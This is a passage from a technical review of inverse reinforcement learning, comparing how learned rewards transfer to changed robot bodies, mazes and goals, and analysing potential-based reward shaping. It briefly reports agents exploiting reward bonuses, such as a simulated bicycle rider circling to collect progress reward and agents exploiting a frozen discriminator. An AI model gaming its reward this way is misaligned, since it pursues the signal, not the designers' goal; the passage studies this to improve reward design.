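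In a separate test with 100 random mazes, active choice without warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often selected mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in an open area of such a maze moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward. An ordinary collection of successful demonstrations would leave such mazes out.

All these experiments use small worlds in which a computer can calculate optimal policies exactly. Whenever the method updates the reward, it needs an optimal policy for each selected dynamics, which takes a lot of computation as the list grows. Human experts may also need practice before they can act well under unfamiliar dynamics. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold when the expert is imperfect, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

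## Measured transfer to changed bodies, layouts and goals

The guarantee Fu and colleagues proved for state-only rewards assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state. Simulated robot tasks usually violate this assumption because their true rewards also penalize effort. Imperfect training can also spoil a reward that is sound in theory, so researchers have to measure transfer.

Researchers usually compare an agent trained on the transferred reward with one trained on the true reward in the target environment, because the target may be harder than the source. For example, a robot with two working legs can't run as fast as one with four, however good its reward is.

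### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues introduced two tests that later papers have repeated. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. A wall forces it to go around on the left in the source maze and on the right in the target maze, while the goal and the effects of its actions stay the same. In the second, the goal stays the same but the body changes. The source is a simulated four-legged ant that runs forward, and the target is the same ant with its two front legs shrunken and disabled. The healthy ant runs with its body sideways to the direction of travel, but the disabled one has to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs.

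In the maze, new agents consistently reached the goal only when trained on state-only AIRL rewards. Agents trained on action-dependent rewards tried to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked. On the disabled ant, agents trained on the state-only reward had an average return of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward. With the alternatives, the ant did not move forward.

GAN-GCL, which AIRL was designed to improve on, uses a discriminator for whole trajectories. It scored about −40 on both tests. Making its reward state-only changed little, because the method failed to learn the task even in the source environment.

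Fu and colleagues also tested GAIL, but they copied its policy into the target environment without further training. It scored −29.9 in the maze and −58.8 on the ant, so the policy did not transfer. Because no new agent trained on GAIL's discriminator, the test did not measure how well the discriminator would work as a frozen reward. In the maze, the copied policy even beat agents retrained on GAN-GCL's rewards, which is another case where retraining on a bad reward gave worse results than using a policy that doesn't adapt.

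Two training details may have contributed to AIRL's success. Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on agent data from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one, so that the final reward would still guide an untrained agent. They also made the reward term g linear. A linear function can reward forward speed but can't represent a winding route through a maze, so g could encode little of the expert's path.

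In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) repeated both tests with a small neural network as the reward and added their own method, empowerment-regularised AIRL (EAIRL). Each figure is a mean over five runs with its standard deviation.

| Reward used in the target environment | Maze | Disabled ant | Share of the true reward's return on the ant |
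|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.7 ± 14.4 | 100% |
| EAIRL, state and action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.4 ± 43.2 | 81% |
| AIRL, state only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.5 ± 27.3 | 41% |
| AIRL, state and action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.1 ± 14.4 | 11% |

The rerun confirms that state-only AIRL transfers better than the action-dependent version. On the ant, state-only AIRL reached 41% of the true reward's return in both papers, so the linear reward was not essential there. But the raw returns differed much more, with agents trained on the true reward with TRPO reaching 315.5 in one paper and 432.7 in the other, a difference of 37%. Differences this large make it risky to compare raw returns across papers.

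State-only AIRL imitated the expert less well than action-dependent AIRL, but its reward transferred better. In Qureshi and colleagues' imitation tests on the healthy ant, the first agent reached 69% of the expert's return with action-dependent AIRL and only 29% with state-only AIRL. Choosing a reward by these scores would have meant picking the action-dependent one, which fails on the disabled ant.

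### Copied scores in the ant comparison

Ni and colleagues used the ant test to compare f-IRL with earlier methods. Their comparison mixes results from two laboratories.

| Method | Reported return on the disabled ant | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, copied policy | −29.9 | Fu and colleagues' score for the maze |
| AIRL | 130.3 | Fu and colleagues, trained with TRPO |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | Own experiment, trained with SAC |
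| Maximum-entropy IRL | 145.5 | Own experiment, trained with SAC |
| f-IRL, best seed | 232.5 | Own experiment, with up to 50 demonstrations |
| True reward | 315.5 | Same value as Fu and colleagues' TRPO result |

The GAIL figure is a copying error. The correct score for the ant is −58.8, but the policy fails either way, so the conclusion doesn't change.

The AIRL figure is a bigger problem because Ni and colleagues could not match the published result when they ran AIRL themselves, so they reported the published one. The 11-point difference between 130.3 and 141.1 could therefore come from the reward, the change of algorithm or the change of laboratory. Ni and colleagues did not know how many demonstrations Fu and colleagues had used, and they give their own number as 16 in one appendix and 32 in another.

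f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL allow a fairer comparison, because the same laboratory trained both with the same settings. They finished 4 points apart, with f-IRL slightly behind. As in the retraining tests on unchanged robots, the ant gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The return of 232.5 comes from the best seed in a setting with more demonstrations, but it is compared with the other methods' old scores. Picking the best seed must explain some of the 91-point gain. If returns varied as much between seeds as in Qureshi and colleagues' runs, the best of three would beat the mean by about 23 to 36 points on average. The gain is larger than that, so the extra demonstrations may well have helped, but maximum-entropy IRL was not tested with them.

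Based on the average figures, f-IRL reaches 45% of the true reward's return and maximum-entropy IRL reaches 46%. Even these shares are uncertain, because the true-reward agent was apparently trained with TRPO and the others with SAC. If SAC can achieve a higher return with the true reward, the shares are lower. The ant test supports the claim that a damaged robot can learn to move forward using frozen rewards from three different methods, at somewhat less than half the return available from the true reward.

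### Why an action-dependent reward did best

EAIRL's 81% is hard to reconcile with the theory, because its reward depends on the action. Qureshi and colleagues attribute part of its advantage over state-only AIRL to the penalty for effort, which a state-only reward can't express. They saw agents trained with a state-only reward move aggressively and sometimes flip over after a few steps. But AIRL's action-dependent reward can express the penalty too, and it reached only 11%, so something else must have contributed to EAIRL's result.

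EAIRL replaces AIRL's free shaping network h with an estimate of *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's choice of action affects what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state:

Φ(s) = max over action distributions of I(a; s' | s)

With deterministic moves, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different next states the agent can reach. In the seven-by-seven room, a robot in the middle can reach four cells, so its empowerment is log 4, or 1.39. In a corner, two of the four actions leave it where it is, so it has three possible outcomes and an empowerment of log 3, or 1.10. EAIRL learns Φ from the agent's own experience, uses it in the discriminator's shaping term, and trains the policy with a related term that favours states with high empowerment.

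The change of shaping term does not by itself make the reward portable. At AIRL's ideal end point with deterministic dynamics, F is the expert's advantage. If V is the value of each state, EAIRL's reward must then be

r(s, a) = r_true(s, a) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

The unwanted terms vanish only if empowerment equals value up to a suitable constant. Near the goal in the room, value rises toward the goal corner while empowerment falls, so the corner has the highest value and the lowest empowerment. An action-dependent reward would store this difference as a bonus on particular actions, a kind of shaping that fails when a wall moves.

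Another explanation, from Qureshi and colleagues, is that the empowerment term keeps the policy from settling too early on a narrow copy of the demonstrations, and that a reward trained against broader behaviour generalises better. This fits the evidence on coverage from retraining in an unchanged environment. However, their comparison with action-dependent AIRL changes both the shaping term and the policy's objective, so it can't show which produced the gain.

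### Does SAC spoil the reward?

Fu and colleagues trained with TRPO, and Ni and colleagues with SAC. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such choices determine much of the outcome. They cite three earlier papers in which AIRL still transferred poorly after SAC replaced TRPO.

For imitation in the source environment, Zhang and colleagues recommend SAC with several policy updates after each discriminator update, to keep the discriminator from overfitting. Ni and colleagues alternated single policy and discriminator updates in their imitation benchmarks, which may be one reason AIRL failed for them. For transfer, Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the reward with PPO and training the new agent with SAC. They report satisfactory transfer with this combination on the ant and in several mazes, including one more complicated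 than the source maze.

To explain why SAC should not learn the reward, they prove that a state-only reward recovered with SAC has the form

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s')] − f(s) + γα E[log π*(a'|s')]

where r is the true reward and π* is the optimal policy in the source environment. The last term depends on that policy and so on the source dynamics. With PPO, they argue, it is absent.

The proof does not establish this difference. It calculates the agent's values with an entropy bonus and the expert's without one, and subtracting one from the other leaves the last term. The bonus cancels if both have the same one, as in Fu and colleagues' original proof. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between the expert's objective and the agent's, which can occur with any algorithm. It can occur with PPO because AIRL's reward for the policy is F − log π, and −log π is already an entropy bonus with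 weight 1.

That second part suggests a better argument for the same advice. An agent that trains on F − log π with SAC receives the entropy bonus twice, for a total weight of 1 + α. With α = 1, the agent behaves as it would at a temperature of 2, which is too random to match the expert even when the reward is right. In longer tasks, this mismatch changes how often the agent visits each state, and the resulting ratio of visits becomes part of the F that AIRL's discriminator learns. PPO without an extra entropy bonus avoids the problem, as would SAC trained on F alone with α = 1.

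Choosing an optimiser is simpler for the new agent in the target environment because the reward no longer changes. The better optimiser is whichever finds a good policy for that reward, and SAC's reuse of old experience is an advantage. The temperature still has to match the one used to learn the reward.

### New situations and rewards over abstract states

The maze and ant tests keep the goal and change the dynamics or layout. A reward can also fail without such changes if the agent enters states the expert never visited. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that leading maximum-entropy methods learn rewards that overfit the demonstrations and give little useful guidance elsewhere, and they propose BC-IRL as an alternative.

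The maximum-entropy update explains this failure, because it changes a state's reward only while the expert and the agent visit that state at different rates. Suppose the expert in the seven-by-seven room always goes up the left wall and then along the top. Once the agent follows the same route, training stops changing the rewards in the rest of the room. A new agent that starts in the bottom-right corner then has to cross cells whose rewards mostly reflect which cells poorly trained agents visited early on.

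One remedy is to learn from several versions of a task and base the reward on what they have in common. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, do this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a few numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. The method learns a reward over this abstract state space, which the versions share. If two robots differ only in ways that the abstraction leaves out, the same reward can work for both.

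Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) tested this method in *ConTraIRL* on four simulated robots, disabling different joints or legs to vary the dynamics. When the goal stayed the same, agents reached 96% to 98% of the return of experts trained on the true reward. They reached only 50% to 57% when the target task combined dynamics and a goal that the demonstrations had never shown together.

### New combinations of body and goal

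ConTraIRL, the new method in that paper, is designed for such combinations. On HalfCheetah, the robot has a working front leg, a working back leg or both, and the goal is to run or walk, forward or backward. Nine of the 12 pairings serve as sources, each with one complete expert trajectory that lists states but no actions. The other three are targets, including one in which a cheetah with only a working front leg has to walk forward. The sources include that body with other goals and that goal with other bodies.

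The method uses two encoders, one for dynamics and one for goals, and divides each task into 20 *phases*, or stages of progress. It trains the dynamics encoder to give similar outputs for expert states with the same body and phase, even if their goals differ. The goal encoder does the same for states with the same goal and phase, even if their bodies differ. The reward for a state s in phase ψ is

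r(s) = z_body(s) · z̄_body(ψ) + z_goal(s) · z̄_goal(ψ)

Here z is the encoder's output for the state, and z̄ is the average output for expert states in that phase. A front-leg cheetah that walks forward therefore earns reward for resembling both experts that share its body and experts that share its goal.

ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% of the return of an expert trained on the true reward on the new combinations. But the reward was not frozen in this test, because the method kept updating the encoders with the new agent's experience in the target environment. It also received a random fifth of the states from one expert trajectory there. Gui and colleagues call these states *anchors*, and they varied the number of anchors on HalfCheetah. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's.

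| Share of target trajectory provided | 20% | 10% | 5% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| PCIL, reward from similarity to expert states | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| SFM, direct matching of the expert's states | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Gui and Doshi's abstract states | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Every method failed without anchors, so the source demonstrations alone did not produce a reward that worked for a new combination. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without anchors is outside the scope of their method. They explain that a familiar body with a familiar goal can still pass through unfamiliar states, and that the encoders learn how to score those states from the anchors. When anchors were scarce, ConTraIRL made the best use of them, which is the strongest evidence that it transfers something from the sources.

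With a fifth of the trajectory available, the advantage is modest. SFM, which learns no explicit reward, reached 88% to 90% across the four robots, while a version of state-only AIRL given labels for the body and the goal reached 82% to 86%. Gui and colleagues credit the separate encoders, because a single-encoder version of their method scored only 27% to 59% on three of the robots. But the AIRL version scored much higher without separating body and goal, so the single-encoder result probably understates what methods that don't separate them can do.

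The separation is also incomplete. A small classifier correctly predicted the goal from the dynamics encoder's output 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted the dynamics from the goal encoder's output 34.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

ConTraIRL also depends on someone writing rules that the environment uses to label every state with its phase. The rules use joint positions, speeds, elapsed time and similar quantities, and they can differ for each body because a damaged robot moves differently. Writing them for a new body requires some idea of how it will perform the task, which is part of what the reward should provide. All the compared methods received the same labels, so the ranking is fair, but the returns would probably be lower without the labels.

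### Robot arms

Manipulation is a harder test because a small error, such as dropping an object, can ruin an attempt. Gui and colleagues also tested ConTraIRL on a simulated robot arm that feeds a person, brings a cup to their mouth or scratches an itch. A pillar stands in one of ten places around the robot, and each target task combines a pillar position and a goal that have both been seen before, but never together. The arm and the person stay the same. With anchors from a fifth of an expert trajectory, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts, SFM in 31% and Gui and Doshi's method in 4%. ConTraIRL's return was 70% of the reference value, a much larger shortfall than on the walking robots.

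*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) addresses the common case where an experimenter has many demonstrations of related tasks but only a few of the target task. Its method, MPG, used between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. In seven manipulation tasks, the positions of the objects, the table, the arm and some distracting objects varied between attempts. Two further tasks varied the start of a maze and the positions of coloured blocks. The state and action spaces stayed the same.

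The block task resembles ConTraIRL's new combinations. The related demonstrations show purple stacked on green, black on blue and green on white, and the target task is to stack purple on blue.

MPG's reward has two parts:

r(s, a, s') = D(s, a) + w [q(s) − q(s')]

The discriminator D takes a demonstration as an extra input and estimates whether a state and action belong to an expert at the demonstrated task. It learns which differences matter from demonstrations of other tasks. The function q estimates how far a state is from the nearest expert state. Training sets q to zero at expert states and pushes it up everywhere else, but q at one state can exceed q at the next by at most 0.001. The value of q at a state therefore settles near 0.001 times the fewest steps in which the agent has been able to reach an expert state from there. With the weight w at 100, each step back towards the expert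 earns a reward of about 0.1.

The second part is potential-based shaping without the discount factor, so an agent can't collect it by moving back and forth.

MPG succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best competing method for each task. The table compares MPG with behavioural cloning from the target demonstrations and with DVD, an earlier method that trains a similar discriminator only on demonstrations and then uses it as a fixed reward.

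| Task | Target demonstrations | MPG | Cloning | DVD, fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 53.6% | 31.7% |
| Block stacking | 25 | 61.6% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 30.5% | 9.0% |
| Lock a door | 10 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 24.8% |
| Unlock a door | 5 | 78.6% | 28.7% | 14.9% |
| Slide a plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| Open a door | 2 | 97.0% | 49.3% | 13.5% |
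| Pull a lever | 25 | 93.2% | 44.5% | 12.2% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 10 | 90.5% | 38.0% | 12.2% |
| Average | | 81.2% | 37.2% | 14.6% |

These results show that demonstrations of related tasks can make up for a shortage of demonstrations of the target task. In most of the environments where Liu and Zhang removed the related tasks, the discriminator added little to what q already provided. With 200 target demonstrations, MPG no longer had a clear advantage over older methods.

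These results do not show that a finished reward transfers, because MPG keeps training both parts of its reward on the agent's experience in the target task. The policy also starts from a cloned one and continues to receive a cloning loss. The results do not measure the shortfall from training on the true reward either. Liu and Zhang use a policy cloned from 2,000 target demonstrations as their reference, because reinforcement learning from scratch without demonstrations does not reach that level on many of these tasks. MPG falls 18.8 points short of perfect success, which could be due to the reward or to the difficulty of learning the task.

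DVD comes closest to testing a frozen reward, and it did worse than cloning on all nine tasks. Its agents started from a cloned policy, so training on the frozen discriminator seems to have made them worse. Liu and Zhang attribute the failure to agents exploiting the reward, as happened when a language model was trained on a frozen discriminator. The DVD discriminator was trained for only 200 gradient steps, without any examples of an agent's mistakes, so one trained for longer against a range of agents might work better.

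## Two ways to add a learned reward to a task reward

A transferred reward has an easier job when the new task already has a reward of its own, even a sparse one. The learned reward then only has to guide the search. An experimenter can add it directly to the task reward:

r = r_task + λ r_prior(s)

The alternative is to use the learned reward as the potential in a shaping term, as Ni and colleagues do with f-IRL's rewards:

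r = r_task + λ [ γ r_prior(s') − r_prior(s) ]

Suay, Brys and colleagues, in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier combined IRL and shaping in a similar way.

Direct addition rewards the agent for staying in states with a high prior reward, while shaping rewards it for moving towards them. Suppose the prior reward is 1 at a table and 0.5 at a door, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. Under direct addition, the agent receives 1 for every step it spends at the table. Under shaping, it receives 0.49 once, for moving from the door to the table. It loses 0.505 if it goes back, and 0.01 for every step it stays at the table.

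Shaping in this form needs a prior reward that depends only on the state. GAIL's usual discriminator also takes the action as input, so it cannot serve as the potential without changes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews an extension to advice about actions, but such advice is safe only if it changes how the agent selects actions, not its reward.

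### Staying put or going to the goal

Suppose an agent starts ten steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The prior reward is 0.05 at the start and zero everywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. At each step the agent receives the reward for the state it occupies, so its first reward at the start is not discounted and the goal is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. The agent can go straight to the goal or stay at the start forever.

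| Plan | Task reward alone | Direct addition | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 0.904 | 0.904 + 0.05λ | 0.904 − 0.05λ |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 5λ | −0.05λ |

Under direct addition, 0.05λ per step adds up to 0.05λ / (1 − 0.99), or 5λ. Staying is the better plan when 4.95λ exceeds 0.904, which means λ is above about 0.18. Waiting before leaving is never the best plan, because if one more step at the start is worth taking, so is every step after it.

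Under shaping, an agent that leaves loses 0.05λ on its first move, and one that stays loses 0.0005λ on every step, which also adds up to 0.05λ. Reaching the goal is therefore 0.904 better than staying, for any λ. This example illustrates the invariance proof and assumes that the potential is zero at the goal.

The threshold of 0.18 also depends on a constant that demonstrations don't determine, because even when IRL works perfectly, it recovers a state-only reward only up to an added constant. If the learned reward is 0.05 higher in every state, including the goal, staying is worth 10λ and becomes optimal at a λ of about 0.10. If it is 0.05 lower in every state, staying is worth nothing, each step toward the goal adds a penalty of 0.05λ, and the threshold rises to about 1.9. All three rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so a λ that is safe for one training run may be unsafe for the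 next.

Agents exploit such bonuses in practice. Bahrpeyma describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly, much like the robot in the seven-by-seven room that received a bonus for every step towards the goal.

Direct addition is still the right choice when the learned reward describes part of what the designer wants. A ship's task reward might reward only reaching port, while a reward learned from navigators also penalises sailing through heavy ice. Shaping prevents the learned reward from changing which policy is optimal, so the best policy would be the one that reaches port soonest, through ice if necessary. With direct addition, the ice penalty could still change the optimal policy. The designer then has to choose λ as a trade-off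 between the two aims and deal with the arbitrary constant in the learned reward before training.

### Where the episode ends

The guarantee for shaping depends on the potentials of the states where episodes end. Over N steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where Φ = λ r_prior. This sum depends on the agent's actions if final states have different potentials.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10, and almost every discount factor in use is above that.

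Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping term on the last step. This only moves the problem back by one step, because the remainder then contains the potential of the second-to-last state, which can also differ between routes. Setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends solves the problem, because the shaping term on the last step then cancels whatever the agent gained by reaching states with high potential. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it.

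Giving all final states the same non-zero potential also works if there is no discounting. With discounting, a positive potential at the end adds more to the return the sooner the episode ends, so it favours short episodes.

Episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps need the same correction. Suppose the example above stops after 30 steps and the start state keeps its potential of 0.05λ when the episode ends. An agent that stays at the start loses only 0.05λ × (1 − 0.99³⁰), or about 0.013λ, to shaping, while an agent that goes to the goal loses the full 0.05λ. Staying becomes optimal once λ exceeds about 24. Shaping without the correction is unsafe for large λ, though much safer than direct addition, which fails in the same 30-step task at a λ of about 0.72.

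Ni and colleagues cite the invariance theorem from *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) for their 30-step point-mass task, but their formula treats the last step like any other. This leaves an extra reward of λγ³⁰ r_prior(s₃₀) for ending in a state with a high prior reward. Their learned reward rises with distance from the start and the goal is in the far corner, so the extra reward probably favours the right policy here, though it would favour the wrong one if the goal were near the start.

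If the potential is set to zero at a time limit, the same state has its usual potential at step 10 but zero at step 30, so the agent has to know how much time is left. Alternatively, the learning algorithm can treat the time limit as an interruption and still estimate the return that would have followed. The potential then keeps its usual value, and the guarantee applies to the task without a time limit instead of the 30-step return.

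The correction can also remove some of the guidance that shaping was meant to provide. If the task reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent stopped next to the goal or never moved. An algorithm that compares whole episodes learns nothing from these failures, although one that learns from individual steps still receives a signal during the episode. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves final states with non-zero potentials, giving up the guarantee in order to learn faster.

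Another approach adds the extra reward directly and subtracts it later. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts all of the extra reward by the end of the episode, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.99, an extra reward of 0.05 would require a deduction of 0.068 thirty steps later. Every policy then keeps its original return, provided each deduction depends only on extra rewards the agent has already received. This allows more kinds of extra reward than potential-based shaping, but it works only in tasks whose episodes end.

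### When the potential is still changing

The proof also assumes that the potential stays fixed, as it does when the reward is frozen. Some methods keep updating the reward while the new agent learns. MPG, for example, continues to train its shaping function q in the target task.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that changes to the potential don't alter the optimal policy if the shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. For example, if the agent enters a state with a potential of 1, it earns γ × 1. If an update raises that potential to 2 before the agent leaves, the shaping reward should still subtract only 1 when it leaves, so that the two terms cancel as before. Subtracting 2 would leave the difference in the agent's return. The conditions on final states still apply.

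This rule is harder to follow with algorithms such as SAC, which learn repeatedly from stored steps. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the rewards of those steps. Recomputing both potentials with the latest reward network gives ordinary shaping under that version of the network, but the agent then has to learn a series of slightly different tasks. Recomputing only the arrival state's potential stops the potentials from cancelling. Bahrpeyma is also more cautious than Devlin and Kudenko about potentials that depend on the agent's own policy or stored data, because with them the shaped task is no longer a fixed task over the environment's states. Freezing the prior reward before the new agent starts training avoids all these difficulties.

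### Shaping as a first guess

If shaping does not change which policy is best, its benefit can only come from changing how the agent learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed exactly what it changes for Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each for the return after taking action a in state s. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

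r + γ max over a' of Q(s', a')

Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with a table Q₀. The other receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). On their first step, the shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s', a') − Q₀(s, a)

The other learner has the same error, because its starting estimates add the same terms, γΦ(s') and −Φ(s), to it. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount. By induction, their updates stay equal and their tables differ by exactly Φ(s) for as long as they have the same experiences.

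That difference is the same for every action in a state, so a learner that chooses actions by comparing their estimates behaves identically in both cases. This includes learners that always take the action with the highest estimate, those that sometimes take a random action instead, and those that choose at random with actions weighted by the exponential of their estimates. For the behavior to match, the potential must also be zero in final states, because the value of a finished episode is zero for both learners.

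Shaping is thus a first guess about how good each state is, and a bad guess slows learning. With λ = 10 in the staying example, the potential at the start is 0.5. Shaping is then equivalent to setting the learner's initial estimates to 0.5 for each action at the start and 0 everywhere else. If the learner moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards its target, its estimate for leaving is 0.45 after it has left once. Each step of staying lowers the estimate for staying by only 0.1%, so back at the start, a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate would stay for about 105 steps before it tried leaving again. Going to the goal is still optimal, but the learner takes much longer to find it.

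The equivalence is exact only under narrow conditions, which *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls unrealistically strict. They exclude neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. They also exclude potentials that change during training, and Devlin and Kudenko proved that no starting table can reproduce the effect of these. Wiewiora recommended initialising the table instead of shaping when there are few states, but suggested that shaping might still be useful in continuous environments. Shaping also works with an existing network whose starting estimates would be awkward to set by hand.

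The arbitrary constant in a recovered reward matters here too. If the potential is higher by c in every state except the final ones, a Q-learner behaves as though all its starting estimates were higher by c. High estimates encourage exploration because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, which makes the untried ones look better. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that in deterministic environments, an agent with high starting estimates finds a goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too low, the time can be exponential.

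A negative potential rewards the agent for ending the episode, even by failing. In a coffee-fetching task from *Reward Machines* (2020), for example, breaking a decoration ends the episode with no task reward. The potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 afterwards, and zero once the episode is over, so breaking a decoration earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. This does not make breaking things optimal, because every way of ending the episode earns the same bonus, but a learner that has not yet found the goal may be drawn to it. A learned reward that happens to be negative everywhere would likewise make decoy goals that end the episode more attractive early in training.

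### Reward or value function?

The potential serves as a first guess at the value of each state, so the ideal potential would be the true value. Grześ notes that Ng, Harada and Russell recommended using the optimal value function, V*, as the potential. V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy. Shaping lowers the optimal value of each state by Φ(s), so with Φ = V* the shaped optimal value is zero everywhere, which should make learning easy, according to course slides from the University of Toronto.

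In the staying example, V* is 0.904 at the start and 0.914 one step closer to the goal. If the agent moves closer, its shaped reward is 0.99 × 0.914 − 0.904, which is zero. If it stays, the shaped reward is −0.009. The agent can therefore recognise the right move from a single step, without having seen the goal. Bahrpeyma describes a theory by Laud and DeJong that explains why this helps. They showed that when few decisions separate an action from an informative reward, learning time depends on a critical region of the environment instead of the environment's full size.

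Even with a perfect potential, the agent's initial value estimates can slow learning. When Φ = V*, the best action in each state has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative one. If all estimates start at zero, an untried bad action looks as good as the best one, so the agent has to try it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this problem in a grid of 25 by 25 cells. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solves it, because the first time the agent tries the best action, its estimate rises above the others and the agent repeats it. Lowering the potential by a small constant has the same effect. Slightly pessimistic initial estimates therefore help when the potential is nearly perfect, but optimistic ones are safer when the potential is poor and the agent still has to search.

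A recovered reward differs from V* because it measures only the immediate reward in a state, while V* also includes the rewards that can follow. Suppose IRL perfectly recovers a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 everywhere else. Used as a potential, this reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the goal's potential must also be zero, so the shaping term disappears and the reward is useless as a potential, even though it is perfect for retraining.

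The reward that Ni and colleagues learned for their point mass is more useful because it rises gradually with distance from the start. It resembles a value function for reaching the far corner, although it was learned with the aim of visiting the whole room evenly. Its usefulness depends on where the new goal is, since it would still reward an agent for moving past a goal in the middle of the room.

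The two quantities also differ in scale. With γ = 0.99, a state that gives a reward of 0.05 on every step forever has a value of 5, or 100 times its reward. If the potential is the reward itself, shaping can therefore have far less influence than direct addition when both use λ = 1, and a good weight for one does not indicate a good weight for the other.

One way to bring the potential closer to the ideal is to train an agent on the prior reward alone and use the agent's estimated value function. If the prior reward is high only at a table, this function rises towards the table from every part of the room. AIRL already learns something similar in its shaping network h. When the environment and goal stay the same, h is a more natural potential for shaping than g, although g is the part worth keeping for retraining.

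A value function transfers less well than a reward, however, because it depends on the environment's dynamics as well as the goal. If a wall has been added since the value function was learned, it would guide the agent into the wall. The experimenter can estimate a new value function from the transferred reward in the target environment, but this means solving another reinforcement learning problem first, which is worthwhile only if the transferred reward is much easier to learn from than the task reward. The estimates also have to be accurate in the states an untrained agent visits, and Sapora and colleagues suspected that a strong policy's estimates are not.

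## Experiments on sparse tasks and tasks with decoy goals

Shaping helps an agent explore only if the potential rises on the way to a goal the agent has not found yet. Ni and colleagues tested whether a learned reward can help exploration in this way in their point-mass room, where SAC without a prior always settled on a decoy goal.

### A point mass, one goal and two decoys

The point starts in one corner. The goal in the opposite corner gives a reward of 1, and the decoys in the other two corners give 0.1. SAC has 270 episodes of 30 moves to learn the task.

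Ni and colleagues derived the prior from a uniform target density over the room rather than from demonstrations. f-IRL learned a reward under which an agent would spread its time as evenly as possible. It does this by raising the reward wherever the agent goes too rarely, and the agent visits the far corner least. The learned reward therefore rises with distance from the start and peaks at the goal, which is 8.5 units away, whereas the decoys are 6 units away. Ni and colleagues then used this reward as a shaping potential with weight λ.

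They trained agents with many combinations of λ and the entropy temperature α and plotted the final task return as a heatmap. With λ at zero, the return was poor at every temperature, so making the agent more random did not solve the task. With f-IRL's prior, agents reached a high return for a large share of the combinations. *Learning Rewards via State Marginal Matching*, a shorter account of the same work by Sikchi, Ni and colleagues, concludes that this prior is more robust and effective than the alternatives. These included discriminators from GAIL and from f-MAX, a related adversarial method that here minimised the reverse KL divergence.

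The size of f-IRL's advantage is unclear, because the heatmap shows returns only as colours and neither account states how many seeds were used for each. The area of high return is also an awkward measure, because it depends on which values of λ the experimenters chose and on the scale of each prior. A discriminator with a shallow slope might need a λ ten times as high to have the same effect. It would then look worse on a shared axis even if its slope led to the right corner.

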